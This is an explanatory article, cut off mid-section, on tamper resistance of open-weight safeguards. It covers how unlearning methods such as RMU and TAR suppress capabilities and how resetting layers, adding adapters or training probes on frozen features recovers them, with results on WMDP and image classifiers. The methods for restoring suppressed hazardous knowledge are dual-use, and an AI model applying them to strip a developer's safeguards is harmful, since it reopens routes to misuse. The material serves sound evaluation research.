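# Recovering suppressed capabilities by resetting layers, adding modules and training on frozen features

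## Open-weight safeguards and the parts of a model an attacker can replace

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before releasing one, a developer may try to suppress its most dangerous capabilities, such as expert knowledge of pathogens or hacking. A suppressed capability is one the model no longer shows once the safeguard is in place, whether or not the underlying knowledge remains. Anyone who downloads the model can try to restore the capability by training the model further (fine-tuning). Tamper resistance is how hard it is to restore a suppressed capability by changing the released model.

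Some attacks leave most of the defended model's weights unchanged and train a new part: a reinitialized layer, a small added module, or a new output stage that takes the model's internal activations as input. These attacks can require little compute, and some defeat safeguards designed only to resist ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers also use them to test safeguards, because a capability that returns after a small change may have been hidden rather than removed.

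The problem is worse for open-weight models than for models that run on a company's own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could withdraw an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 when outsiders found it sycophantic, but cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards on open-weight models much easier to remove in general. Users can delete any filters placed around the model, so lasting protection has to be in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the modifications this protection must withstand, including fine-tuning, pruning and merging with other models, and concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across that range.

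### Layers, features and a readout

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a vector of numbers, by a matrix of trained weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. Language models also have machinery for relating words to one another, but they are still chains of layers. The vectors at the intermediate layers are called features, or activations. A final readout, or head, turns the last features into an answer, such as a score for each image class or for each possible next fragment of text.

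Cut the chain at any layer and the model falls into two parts:

f(x) = h(φ(x))

Here x is the input, φ is the backbone, which computes the features, and h is everything after the cut. The form of h depends on where we choose to cut the model. If the cut is just before the final head, h is a single linear map, h(z) = Wz + b, with one row of W for each possible answer. If the cut is earlier, h contains several layers as well as the final head.

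Suppose a developer wants to remove the truck class from a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. Setting the truck entry of b to a huge negative number stops the model from ever outputting "truck", but leaves φ unchanged. If truck photographs were close together in feature space before, they still are, and anyone with a few labelled truck photographs can train a new W to get the class back. To prevent this, the developer has to change φ, and the result depends on how many of its layers change and how.

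### What the attacker has

The attacker has all the weights, chooses the training procedure and has some data for the task, but lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) sets this last condition because someone willing to use a significant fraction of the original training compute could build a model with no safeguards at all. Its attackers fine-tune for roughly 1,000 to 5,000 steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also excludes attackers with the resources for distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the released one.

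An attacker who picks the training procedure also picks which parameters to train. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this choice as an attack protocol A, which specifies the trainable parameters, the optimizer, the step sizes and how the data is sampled. The recovery time τ(θ; A) is the first step at which the expected loss on the attack data falls to a threshold ε, starting from released weights θ. A developer who claims that recovery takes at least B steps has to show that B is no larger than τ for every protocol in the family of attacks considered, so the fastest protocol sets the limit. Changing the list of trainable parameters yields a different protocol, so a long recovery time under full fine-tuning does not guarantee a long one when the attacker trains a single new layer.

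No one expects τ to be infinite. Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only aim to make removing it laborious. The effort an attack takes therefore matters as much as whether it succeeds.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The developer supplies a forget set, whose influence should go, and a retain set, on which performance should stay; the standard of comparison is a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. A much-used method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced. Cut the model at some layer, write φ for the original features there and φ′ for the features under training, and RMU minimizes

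E‖φ′(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α·E‖φ′(x_retain) − φ(x_retain)‖²

where u is a fixed random direction, c a scale and α a weight, with the averages running over the words of each text. On hazardous text the features move towards a large meaningless vector that later layers cannot process, while on harmless text they stay near their old values. In practice RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. Every other layer keeps its original weights, and Li and colleagues themselves allow that the method may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it.

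A second approach trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa and colleagues, repeatedly simulates a short attack, measures how much capability it recovers, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the next attack recovers less. Another term in the loss protects performance on harmless data. The resistance a model gains depends on which attacks are simulated, and TAR later proved vulnerable to fine-tuning with adapters.

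Other defences slow training down. Gradient descent is stable only if it takes small steps where the loss curves sharply, so a developer can force an attacker to take small steps by making the curvature very large. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues do this by scaling up the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) of chosen weight matrices and inserting a layer that cancels the effect on the output. This function-preserving reparameterization leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes fine-tuning very slow.

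Filtering pretraining data is an earlier safeguard, meant to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after screening out documents on dual-use biology. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models resisted far longer fine-tuning than models with earlier safeguards had, though the reason is now in dispute.

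### Resetting, adding and reading out

In this example, a released model has three layers, L1 to L3, and a readout R. An asterisk marks fresh weights that the attacker trains, and all other weights stay frozen.

```
released        x → L1 → L2 → L3  → R → answer
reset a part    x → L1 → L2 → L3* → R → answer
add a part      x → L1 → L2 → A*  → L3 → R → answer
new readout     x → L1 → L2 → P*  → answer      (L3 and R unused)
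```

With the cut after L2, the released model is h(φ(x)), where h stands for L3 followed by R. All three attacks leave φ alone.

Resetting, or re-initialization, replaces a layer's trained weights with random ones and trains that layer again. This erases the safeguard's changes to the layer, along with everything useful the layer did. In the diagram, L1, L2 and R are unchanged.

Adding a part leaves every released weight in place, so the model becomes h(A(φ(x))), where A is the new part. It can be a whole layer, as here, or an adapter, which is a small trainable module attached to a frozen model. The most common adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is attached to a weight matrix rather than inserted between layers. It adds the product of two thin matrices to the weight matrix, and the attacker trains only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights,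 a rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536.

A new readout computes P(φ(x)) and bypasses the rest of the model, including any safeguard there. If P is a single linear map, it is a linear probe. The attacker gets less for the effort, because a probe trained to choose among four answers cannot do anything else, such as write a paragraph of explanation.

### WMDP, the usual yardstick

Published tests on hazardous knowledge mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, by Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing dangerous information, experts wrote questions about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, and withheld anything they considered sensitive. As a check, Li and colleagues tested one model on 122 withheld biology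 questions before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public set.

A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can help, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. Some correct answers may also come from test-taking shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions, and they kept only the 868 that other models could not guess from the options alone. A rise from 25% to 40% after an attack may therefore mean only that the model has learned such shortcuts.

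*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight suppression methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which starts at 70% on WMDP's biology questions. The methods lowered its score to between 24% and 32%. The best tampering attack on each suppressed model then raised seven of the eight scores to between 57% and 71%. The eighth model, suppressed with TAR, reached only 36%, but it had also lost most of its fluency. The recovered scores are hard to interpret because some of the attacks fine-tuned on biology papers from WMDP's forget set, which includes papers the question writers had worked from.

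### Why a capability comes back

If the truck class returns after an attack, there are three possible explanations. One is retained knowledge, where the backbone φ still represented trucks and the attack only reconnected that representation to the output. Another is general features, where φ held nothing specific to trucks, but the wheels, edges and metal surfaces it had learned from other pictures made trucks quick to relearn. The third is reteaching, where the new component learned trucks from the attacker's own labelled photographs and relied very little on φ. Only retained knowledge means that the safeguard failed to remove what it was meant to remove, and nearly every dispute over these attacks is about which of the three occurred.

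Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ruled out reteaching by using facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They unlearned all of the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning when one organisation was founded does not help a model work out when an unrelated treaty was signed, so if the held-out facts also returned, they were still in the weights. For every method tested on knowledge from pretraining, accuracy on the held-out facts was at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

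The control used invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays after retraining on the others, against 25% for guessing, so retraining adds very little knowledge of the held-out facts. Retraining also does not always recover hidden knowledge. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three unlearning methods held recovery below 35%. However, a failure to recover facts is weaker evidence than a success, because a method that hid each fact in a different place might prevent recovery while leaving all the facts in the weights. The test also requires facts that can be learned independently, so it does not work for a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

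Something similar happens without any unlearning. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned a language model on terms from a gene catalogue and left out 379 terms. The model still went from wrong to right on 22 of the omitted terms, and the base model had already shown latent knowledge of most of those 22.

General features are harder to rule out, because they would help even a model that had never seen the forget set. *Removing Information Content* states formally that harmless data and fixed pretrained features can support a harmful task even when they are statistically independent of any harmful sample. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) gives a practical example from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The retrained reference model had never seen the forget-set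 questions, but a considerable portion of its answers contained the supposedly missing knowledge, probably because the retained examples resembled those in the forget set.

The speed of recovery is hard to interpret by itself. Deeb and Roger object to relearning time as a measure because it has no reliable baseline. If a capability returns in fifty steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how long a model without the knowledge would take. The natural comparison is a model retrained without that knowledge and put through the same attack. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses this comparison to define the problem: fine-tuning on harmless data should ideally not bring the forgotten content back in a retrained model, but often does in an unlearned one. Retraining a small image classifier is easy, but retraining a large language model means paying for pretraining again, which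 is why most published attacks on such models lack the control needed to determine what they recovered.

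## Training a new readout on frozen features

Small image classifiers are an exception, because the retrained reference takes little compute to train. Most experiments on them use the simplest attack, which keeps the whole backbone frozen and fits a new readout to its features.

### Fitting a linear probe

Take the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks again, after its developer has suppressed trucks. Fitting a linear probe to it takes four steps:

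1. Collect labelled photographs of all three classes and set some aside for testing.
2. Run each remaining photograph x through the frozen backbone once, and store its features z = φ(x) with its label y.
3. Find the W and b that minimize the average of −log p_y over the stored features, where p = softmax(Wz + b). The softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum.
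4. Run the test photographs through the backbone and the new readout, and count how many trucks come out as trucks.

Step 3 is ordinary logistic regression on the frozen features. Its loss is convex in W and b, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. ResNet-18, the network used in most of these experiments, outputs 512 features before its final layer, so a ten-class probe has 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 parameters, compared with about 11 million in the network. No gradient passes back through the backbone, so a defence can stop a probe only by changing the features.

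Success on new photographs shows that the probe has done more than memorize its training examples. Training could still have retaught the capability, because the probe trains on labelled trucks. This is less likely with a simpler readout.

One of them is nearest-class-mean classification. Average the stored features of each class c to get a mean μ_c, and assign a new photograph to the class whose mean is closest. This too is a linear readout, since

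‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2μ_c·z + ‖μ_c‖²

and ‖z‖² is the same for every class. The closest mean is therefore the one with the largest score 2μ_c·z − ‖μ_c‖², which is what a head with row 2μ_c and bias −‖μ_c‖² computes. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, turned this into an attack. They compute the forgotten class's mean from a few photographs, sometimes only one, and overwrite that class's row and bias with a blend of the new values and the old ones. They set the blend so that accuracy on the retained classes drops by no more than 1%. The attack restored forgotten classes across a range of unlearning methods, while fine-tuning on equally few photographs mostly failed, or succeeded only by damaging the rest of the model.

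Head-only retraining is a third option. The attacker freezes the backbone and continues training the released head instead of starting with a newly initialized one.

### How a class can vanish while its features stay

These attacks work so well on some models because unlearning can remove a class from the outputs without touching the backbone. Suppose the backbone produces just two features, and the photographs of each class gather around a point on a circle of radius 1, with the three points 120 degrees apart:

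- cat: μ₁ = (1, 0)
- dog: μ₂ = (−½, √3/2)
- truck: μ₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

We set each row of W to its class mean and b to 0. A photograph's score for a class is then the cosine of the angle between its features and that class's mean, so a truck scores 1 as a truck and −½ as a cat or a dog. We then flip the sign of the truck row, which makes it (½, √3/2), and change nothing else.

| Photograph | Cat score | Dog score | Truck score before | Truck score after |
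|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| Dog | −½ | 1 | −½ | ½ |
| Truck | −½ | −½ | 1 | −1 |

Cat and dog photographs still get their highest scores from their own rows. Truck photographs now get their lowest score from the truck row, and small variations between them determine whether the model labels them as cats or dogs. The model scores 0% on trucks and 100% on everything else, although its features have not changed. An attacker can recover μ₃ by averaging the features of a few trucks, and putting it in the truck row restores the original classifier. In this symmetrical layout, the attacker does not need any truck photographs, because the three means sum to zero and so μ₃ = −(μ₁ + μ₂).

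The flip slightly reduces the model's margin for error. The new truck row points midway between cat and dog, so a cat's features can deviate only 30 degrees from their mean toward the dogs before the model labels it a truck. Before the flip, the limit was 60 degrees, and the model labeled a cat beyond it a dog. If the clusters are tight, no photograph falls between these two limits.

Well-trained classifiers come close to this picture. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which appears when training continues after the training error has almost reached zero. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean. The means, measured from their common centre, spread out until they are all equally far apart. Each row of the head lines up with its class mean, and the head's predictions approach those of a nearest-class-mean classifier. With three classes, the means form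 the triangle above. With K classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(K−1), so the means of ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, proved that a common form of unlearning flips the forgotten class's row in the classifier head, so that it points opposite the class mean. The proof assumes a fully collapsed model with fixed features and an objective that raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The best head then gives the forgotten class k the row −(1−γ)μ_k, where μ_k is the class mean and γ is between 0 and 1. The row of every other class i is proportional to αμ_i + βμ_k, with α and β also between 0 and 1, so the retained rows lean a little towards the forgotten class's mean. They call this feature-classifier misalignment. They also found that unlearning in trained networks moved the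 forgotten class's row away from its class mean and left the other rows close to theirs.

The proof assumes that the features stay fixed, which real unlearning methods do not guarantee. So Gao and colleagues also ran the methods with everything but the head frozen. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, changing only the head let one method reduce accuracy on a forgotten class to 0% while keeping 93.39% on the others. With the whole network free to change, the same method got 0% and 92.93%, so the two models cannot be distinguished by testing only their outputs.

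### Recovering a class without any pictures of it

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) retrain the head without photographs. They draw random vectors in feature space and pass them through the released head. For each retained class, they keep the vectors that the head most confidently assigns to it, with that label, and relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten class. They then train the head on this synthetic set, with the backbone frozen, and test it on real photographs.

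The triangle shows why this can work. Among vectors of a given length, the flipped head's confidence is lowest at 240 degrees, where the trucks are. More generally, a training step moves the forgotten class's row towards the average of the relabelled vectors, which raises the scores of real trucks if that average points in roughly the same direction as their mean features. Dehghani and colleagues prove a version of this condition for a single step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it does not guarantee that the full procedure will recover the class.

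The training uses no real truck images, so reteaching cannot explain a recovery, but general features still can. Dehghani and colleagues tested models unlearned with several leading methods on CIFAR-10 and two datasets with more classes. They recovered forgotten classes, but only some of those methods allowed more recovery than the same procedure achieved on a retrained reference model.

### Probing unlearned classifiers

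Gao and colleagues report the fullest set of probe results. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs in 100 classes, and the larger ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They unlearned either one class or a group of classes, then trained a linear probe on labelled photographs of every class, including the forgotten ones. They repeated each experiment with 5 to 10 choices of what to forget.

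Random-label unlearning trains the model on the photographs to be forgotten, using wrong labels. SalUn does the same but updates only the weights with the largest gradients. UNSIR trains the model on noise designed to disrupt the forgotten class, then repairs the model on the retained photographs. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on the retained photographs and diverge from it on the forgotten ones. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forgotten photographs while lowering it on the retained ones. SVD removes the directions in feature space that distinguish the forgotten class, without any training.

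Random-label unlearning of one CIFAR-10 class reduced the model's accuracy on that class to 0%. A probe on the unlearned model's features still reached 92.49%, compared with 94.02% for a probe on the original model. In a run that tracked the unlearning of airplanes step by step, output accuracy fell to zero within the first few iterations, while probe accuracy barely changed throughout. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes in four of the six settings.

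| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02% | 75.00% | 75.90% | 66.08% |
| Random-label | 92.49% | 79.00% | 72.08% | 57.82% |
| SalUn | 92.57% | 77.80% | 72.66% | 56.52% |
| UNSIR | 85.29% | 73.60% | 67.64% | 61.10% |
| SCRUB | 74.79% | 72.40% | 66.92% | 56.90% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09% | 67.20% | 62.32% | 54.68% |
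| SVD | 61.80% | 67.00% | 74.08% | 63.64% |
| Retrained reference | 77.35% | 85.20% | 60.94% | 30.36% |

At the output, nearly all of these unlearned models score below 15% on the forgotten classes, and most score below 1%. The exception is SVD, which scores 56% and 59% when used to forget a group.

### What a model that never saw the class can do

The bottom row of the table changes how to interpret the others, because a probe identifies the forgotten CIFAR-10 class 77.35% of the time even on the retrained reference, which never saw that class. General features learned from cars and other classes, together with the probe's own labelled examples, are enough to reach that accuracy.

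Most of the 92.49% recovered after random-label unlearning needs no retained knowledge, since the reference reaches 77.35%. The unlearned model exceeds the reference by 92.49 − 77.35 = 15.14 points, about a sixth of its total. However, training on the class gave the original model an advantage of only 94.02 − 77.35 = 16.67 points under a probe. The unlearned model keeps 91% of that advantage, so random-label unlearning removed almost nothing that a probe could detect.

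By the same calculation, SalUn also keeps 91% of the advantage and UNSIR keeps 48%. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD score below the reference, meaning that their features separate the forgotten class less well than those of a model that never saw it. They may still retain some knowledge of the class, because a method can damage general features without removing all class-specific knowledge. The percentages are rough because the reference's score has a standard deviation of 4.55 points across the ten choices of class, and because subtraction assumes that the effects of retained knowledge and general features add up.

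When a single CIFAR-100 class is forgotten, the probe's accuracy on that class is 85.20% for the reference, higher than for any unlearned model and ten points higher than for the original. This is surprising because the original trained on the class, which should make it easier to read out. Some of the gap may be noise, since the test covers only five classes with 100 photographs each, and the original's score has a standard deviation of 11.64 points across them. The probe may also be assigning too many photographs to the forgotten class. On the reference, it misclassifies about 190 more of the 9,900 test photographs from retained classes than the model's own head does. If many of those were assigned to the forgotten class, the probe's accuracy on that class would overstate how well the features distinguish it, because this measure ignores false positives.

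The result is clearer when a whole group of related classes is forgotten. With ten CIFAR-100 classes forgotten, the reference falls to 60.94% and every unlearned model beats it. With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes forgotten, it falls to 30.36% and the unlearned models lead it by 24 to 33 points. A reference that lacks all vehicles has much less to learn from than one that lacks only trucks, which can still learn from cars. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, build on this idea by forgetting classes that are similar to a later test task, because forgetting random classes leaves too many related ones behind. For example, they remove the classes closest to a test on 200 species of birds.

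Pretraining can make the reference useless. Gao and colleagues repeated their tests on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs, including many of animals and vehicles. They built the reference from the same pretrained weights and left out the forgotten class only during fine-tuning. On one CIFAR-10 class, the reference's probe reached 97.71%, against 98.17% for the original model. The reference had in effect already been trained on the class, so the experiment could detect retained knowledge only within a gap of less than half a point.

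How much the reference matters also depends on what the developer wants. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two goals that are both called unlearning. Untraining aims to produce the model that would have resulted from training without the forget set, so the retrained reference is its perfect outcome. Unlearning, in the narrower sense the paper proposes, aims to remove the wider concept that the forget set represents. Someone who asks a company to delete their photographs wants untraining, while a developer trying to suppress a dangerous capability wants the concept removed, because an attacker can use a truck detector with 77% accuracy just as well if it relies entirely on general features. For that developer, the probe's total accuracy measures the remaining danger, and the excess over the reference measures how far the unlearning method fell short of retraining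 without the forget set.

### Tying the head to the features

If unlearning takes the easy option of changing the head, one remedy is to prevent the method from updating it. Gao and colleagues rebuild the head at the start of every pass through the data, setting each row to the centred mean of its class's current features. They then freeze the head and let the unlearning method update only the backbone. No row can flip away from its class mean, so the method has to change the features.

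On one CIFAR-10 class, this worked very well with UNSIR, where probe accuracy fell from 85.29% to 31.16% with almost no loss on the retained classes. With SCRUB it fell from 74.79% to 60.68%. It fell only from 92.49% to 85.71% with random-label unlearning and from 92.57% to 84.68% with SalUn, and it did not fall with NegGrad+. Gao and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that the method consistently brings probe accuracy below the retrained reference. Random-label unlearning and SalUn stay above the reference's 77.35% on CIFAR-10, and on 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes four of the five combinations stay above its 30.36%.

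The tied head also weakens forgetting at the output. With it, the model still recognizes the forgotten class 80.70% of the time after random-label unlearning, so it has hardly forgotten the class at all. Even after UNSIR, it does so 12.91% of the time. The head can no longer mask what the features contain, so the outputs reflect more accurately what the model has retained but filter less of it from users.

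### Untrained networks, arbitrary labels and usable information

An untrained network gives a lower baseline than a retrained one. Even random weights pass on some of a photograph's colour and texture, which a readout can use. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a nearest-class-mean attack that uses five photographs of the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 25.5% of the class from an untrained ResNet-18, 41.5% from a retrained reference, and 93.2% from a model that SalUn had unlearned. Colour and texture can therefore explain just over a quarter of the recovery from the SalUn model, and general features can explain less than half.

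On CIFAR-100, the same attack got 22.4% from the untrained network and 25.5% from both the reference and the SalUn model. The gap of only 3.1 points shows that the attack was hardly using what the networks had learned. Without the untrained baseline, 25.5% might look like modest recovery on a 100-class problem.

A different control measures how much the readout can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in 2019, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's features. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe that predicts the labels well must have memorized which word gets which label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Comparing probes by selectivity instead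 of accuracy can reverse a conclusion. In the model they studied, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were much more selective.

The idea does not carry over directly to photographs. Unlike words, photographs do not recur in the test data, so nobody could predict random labels for new ones, and accuracy on the control would always be at chance. A closer equivalent for the truck classifier would be a class that no version of the model ever saw, such as tractors. If a probe learns tractors as accurately as trucks from the same number of examples, its success with trucks is no evidence that the model remembers them. This test needs no retraining, but the new class must be about as hard as the old one. Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, which a model could not have known, serve the same purpose for facts.

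Behind all these controls is a problem with saying that information is "still in" the features. In the sense of classical information theory, a photograph of a truck contains everything needed to identify it, and no backbone can add to that. An attacker with an unlimited decoder could throw the backbone away and work from the pixels. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in 2020, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by measuring information relative to a family V of permitted decoders:

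I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average of −log₂ p_y that any decoder in V can achieve using the features Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without them. With three equally common classes, H_V(Y) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the best linear readout on the unlearned model has an average loss of 0.20 bits, the features hold 1.38 usable bits about the class. If the loss on the retrained reference is 0.60 bits, that model's features hold 0.98 usable bits, and the unlearned model has an excess of 0.40. H_V(Y) cancels in the subtraction, so the excess is the difference between the two readouts' test losses.

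Unlike classical information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input, and training a classifier makes class information usable by a linear head. Usable information also depends on the readout family V, so two readouts can give different results for the same pair of models without either being wrong. In Habbati and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the SalUn model beats the reference by 51.7 points with nearest class means, but by only 6.2 points with a linear probe (98.0% against 91.8%). A full probe with plenty of labelled data can extract a class even when its features are scattered, so it does well on both models. An attack that uses only five photographs of the class needs the features to form a tight cluster, which they do only in the model that once trained on the class.

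### Where the studies disagree

Three groups ran nearly the same experiment, training a linear probe on the final features of a ResNet-18 that had been made to forget one CIFAR-10 class. Their retrained reference models scored 77.35% (Gao and colleagues), 91.8% (Habbati and colleagues) and 45.14% (Yong, Ong and Chan, *Erased, but Not Gone*, 2026). The last score is probably so low because the probe trained for only ten passes through the data, and a probe that stops early picks up only the most prominent structure in the features. A reference score therefore depends on the probe as well as the model, so a score from one paper is not a suitable reference for another. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) measures probe recovery by its difference from a matched retrained model, on the grounds that visual features separate classes anyway.

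The groups agree more on how the methods compare with the reference. SalUn exceeds the reference on CIFAR-10 in both studies that tested it, by 15 points for Gao and colleagues and 6 for Habbati and colleagues. SCRUB is close to the reference for both Gao and colleagues (74.79% against 77.35%) and Yong and colleagues (46.02% against 45.14%). It is further from the reference on harder tasks, exceeding it by 27 points when there are 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes to forget.

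Results from two of the groups conflict on single CIFAR-100 classes. Gao and colleagues' SalUn model scores 7.4 points below the reference, while Habbati and colleagues' scores 5.1 points above it, at 92.5% against 87.4%. Habbati and colleagues tested ten classes and Gao and colleagues tested five, with three random seeds each. But Habbati and colleagues trained their reference for 40 passes and the original model for 182, so the reference may have had weaker features. Their probe scores are also far above the 72 to 74% that their models get on retained classes, which makes the two sets of numbers hard to compare. It is still unclear whether the effect is positive or negative for a single CIFAR-100 class.

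Habbati and colleagues also showed that the choice of readout can mislead an auditor. SalUn appears to succeed on CIFAR-100 under the nearest-class-mean test, where recovery drops from 67.9% in the original model to 25.5%, the same as in the reference. They then froze the last block of layers and the head, and updated only the earlier layers during unlearning. Output accuracy on the forgotten class again fell to between 0 and 4%, but the nearest-class-mean attack recovered 59.0%. The linear probe scored 92% in both cases. Updating the last block had broken up the class's cluster, but a linear probe could still find the class just as easily, so an auditor who relied on class means would have approved a model from which almost nothing had been erased.

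Some studies compare the features without a readout. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. To see how much retrained models differ among themselves, Yong and colleagues trained ten retrained references from different random seeds and found CKA values between about 0.78 and 0.84 on the forgotten class. All seven unlearning methods they tested fell below that range. SCRUB scored 0.517, which shows that its features were arranged differently from the reference's, even though the class was equally hard to read out from both with a probe.

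At a larger scale, Kim and colleagues unlearned 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50. Every method left features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained reference's, and updating only the last layer often gave nearly the same result as updating everything. This supports Gao and colleagues' account that most of the forgetting happens in the last layer. But random labelling and SalUn, which had left CIFAR-10 features almost intact, changed the ImageNet features so much that they were unlike those of either model. The training data may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues ran these two methods on the forget set alone, whereas Habbati and colleagues' version also trained on retained photographs, which helps preserve the features.

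A model with a high probe score can still resist some attacks. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on five photographs of the forgotten class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on new ones. Seven of the ten retrained references reached that accuracy, in 44 to 48 passes. Models unlearned with SSD, which shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, took 25 to 35, so they had a head start. A probe recovered 74.68% of the class from models unlearned with Amnesiac, slightly more than the 70.24% for SSD, yet none of the three Amnesiac runs reached 90% within the training budget. Someone who tested Amnesiac only by fine-tuning on five photographs would have judged it safe, even though a new readout trained on enough labelled data recovers most of the class.

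## Hazardous knowledge in the intermediate activations of language models

Hazardous knowledge consists of thousands of separate facts, whereas a forgotten image class is one label among ten or a hundred. Retraining a reference model without that knowledge is also usually too expensive. Researchers have still tried the same approach, keeping the released weights unchanged and searching the features at each layer for answers that the model no longer outputs. On models unlearned with RMU, these readouts find almost nothing. Other tests on the same models recover most or all of the lost accuracy, so a failed readout is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

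### Two ways to read a layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives:

z_new = z + g(z)

Here g is the layer's own computation, which also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the model's answer is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D scores highest.

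A linear probe replaces everything after the chosen layer with a new matrix of four rows, one for each letter. The attacker trains a separate probe for each layer on questions labelled with the correct letter, then tests it on other questions. The training labels contain little information about the test answers, since C may be correct in one question because of a fact about rivers and in another because of a fact about composers. To do well on new questions, the probe needs a feature that already marks the right option, and the model can only have computed that feature from its own knowledge. Reteaching is therefore less of a worry than with truck photographs, which all show the same kind of object, but it remains possible because some WMDP questions depend on the same facts.

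The logit lens needs no training at all. It applies the model's own output matrix to the features z of an earlier layer,

s = U · norm(z)

where norm is the usual rescaling, and takes the highest of the four letter scores. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It works because every layer adds to the same running vector, so an answer often takes the form that U can read some way before the last layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's ordinary answer.

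The lens has no parameters to fit, so it cannot learn answers from labels, and a high score means that the features already pointed to the right option. It can miss an answer that the features encode in another form. A probe can find such an answer, but it can go wrong in many more ways. A four-way probe on features of 4,096 numbers, the width of many 7-billion-parameter models, has 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 16,388 parameters to fit.

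### How RMU disturbs the features

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with 32 layers numbered from 0. They used it to push the features of hazardous text at layer 7 towards RMU's large, meaningless vector. Training therefore changed only layers 5, 6 and 7, and within them only the parts that process each token separately.

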